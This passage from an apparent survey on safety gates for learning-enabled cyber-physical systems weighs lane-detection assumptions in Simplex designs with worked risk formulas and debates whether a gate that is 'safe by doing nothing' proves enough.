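The lane link improves usefulness, but the guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The executor's check must be sound, the sensors must work, all obstacles must be stationary, and the car must stay below the calculated speed. Lane detection must also be correct. Bansal and colleagues compare this last assumption to the usual one that the brakes work. They argue that safe driving already depends on lane detection, because a car that misjudges its lane can drift into oncoming traffic whatever the executor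 does.

The comparison with brakes is only partly convincing. Suppose the learned system misses an obstacle straight ahead and also misplaces the lane boundary, so the obstacle appears to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would still brake, while Synergistic Simplex might only release the accelerator.

Their own formulas show the difference. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane-detection fault alone leads to unsafe driving, *f*₂ the chance that an obstacle-detection fault does so without protection, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane-detection fault misleads the executor. When both learned functions fail, the risks are:

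| Design | Risk | Example with *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.9, *f*₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 0.56 |
| Learned system alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 0.92 |

Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal and note that neither design's guarantee covers this case. The extra risk is small only if lane faults rarely mislead the executor or rarely coincide with missed obstacles. In their tests, one neural network produced both the lane and obstacle outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so a dirty lens could easily cause both faults.

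Wan and colleagues' analysis helps show where the disagreement lies. Learned information can't weaken a gate if it only removes actions from the permitted set. Lane detection adds actions to that set, because it lets the car keep driving where the stricter executor would have stopped. Engineers could replace the learned obstacle detector without a new safety argument, but a new lane detector would need its own evidence.

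### Safe by doing nothing

A gate that rejects everything satisfies the safety theorems if the fallback works. Critics can therefore object that the guarantee is too easy to achieve and is little evidence that a system is any good. The fallback in Jagtap and colleagues' design can keep a machine safe on its own, but it makes no progress on the task. Wan and colleagues' inequality also allows safety without progress, because if the gate never permits the useful action, β is 1 and the risk α can be zero however poor the sensors are.

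Defenders of the architecture reply that different components are responsible for safety and usefulness. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the fallback only has to maintain or recover safety, not match what the policy can do. This is a good reason to keep the fallback simple, but usefulness still needs to be measured. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends reporting false alarms, delays, safety margins, completed tasks and successful recoveries. For Black-Box Simplex, Mehmood and colleagues also proved when the gate must let the policy act.

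A second reply is that engineers can often reduce caution without giving up safety. Wan and colleagues show that a more precise state estimate never shrinks the set of actions the gate can certify, and may enlarge it. For example, the robot must stay 5 metres from an obstacle and may approach at no more than 0.5(*d* − 5) metres per second, where *d* is its distance in metres. If it measures 9 metres and the error can be 2 metres, the gate must use 7 metres and limit the speed to 1 metre per second. If the error is at most half a metre, the gate can use 8.5 metres and raise the limit to 1.75 metres per second. Both limits are safe, but the better sensor lets the robot move 75% faster.

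Doing nothing can also be dangerous. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a stalled robotaxi may block an ambulance. If the specification counts such harms, a gate that always waits no longer satisfies it. Every action available to the executor may then break some rule, as happened with the Australian grid's solver when demand exceeded supply. Someone has to decide in advance which harm is worse, and a proof can only show that the executor follows that decision.
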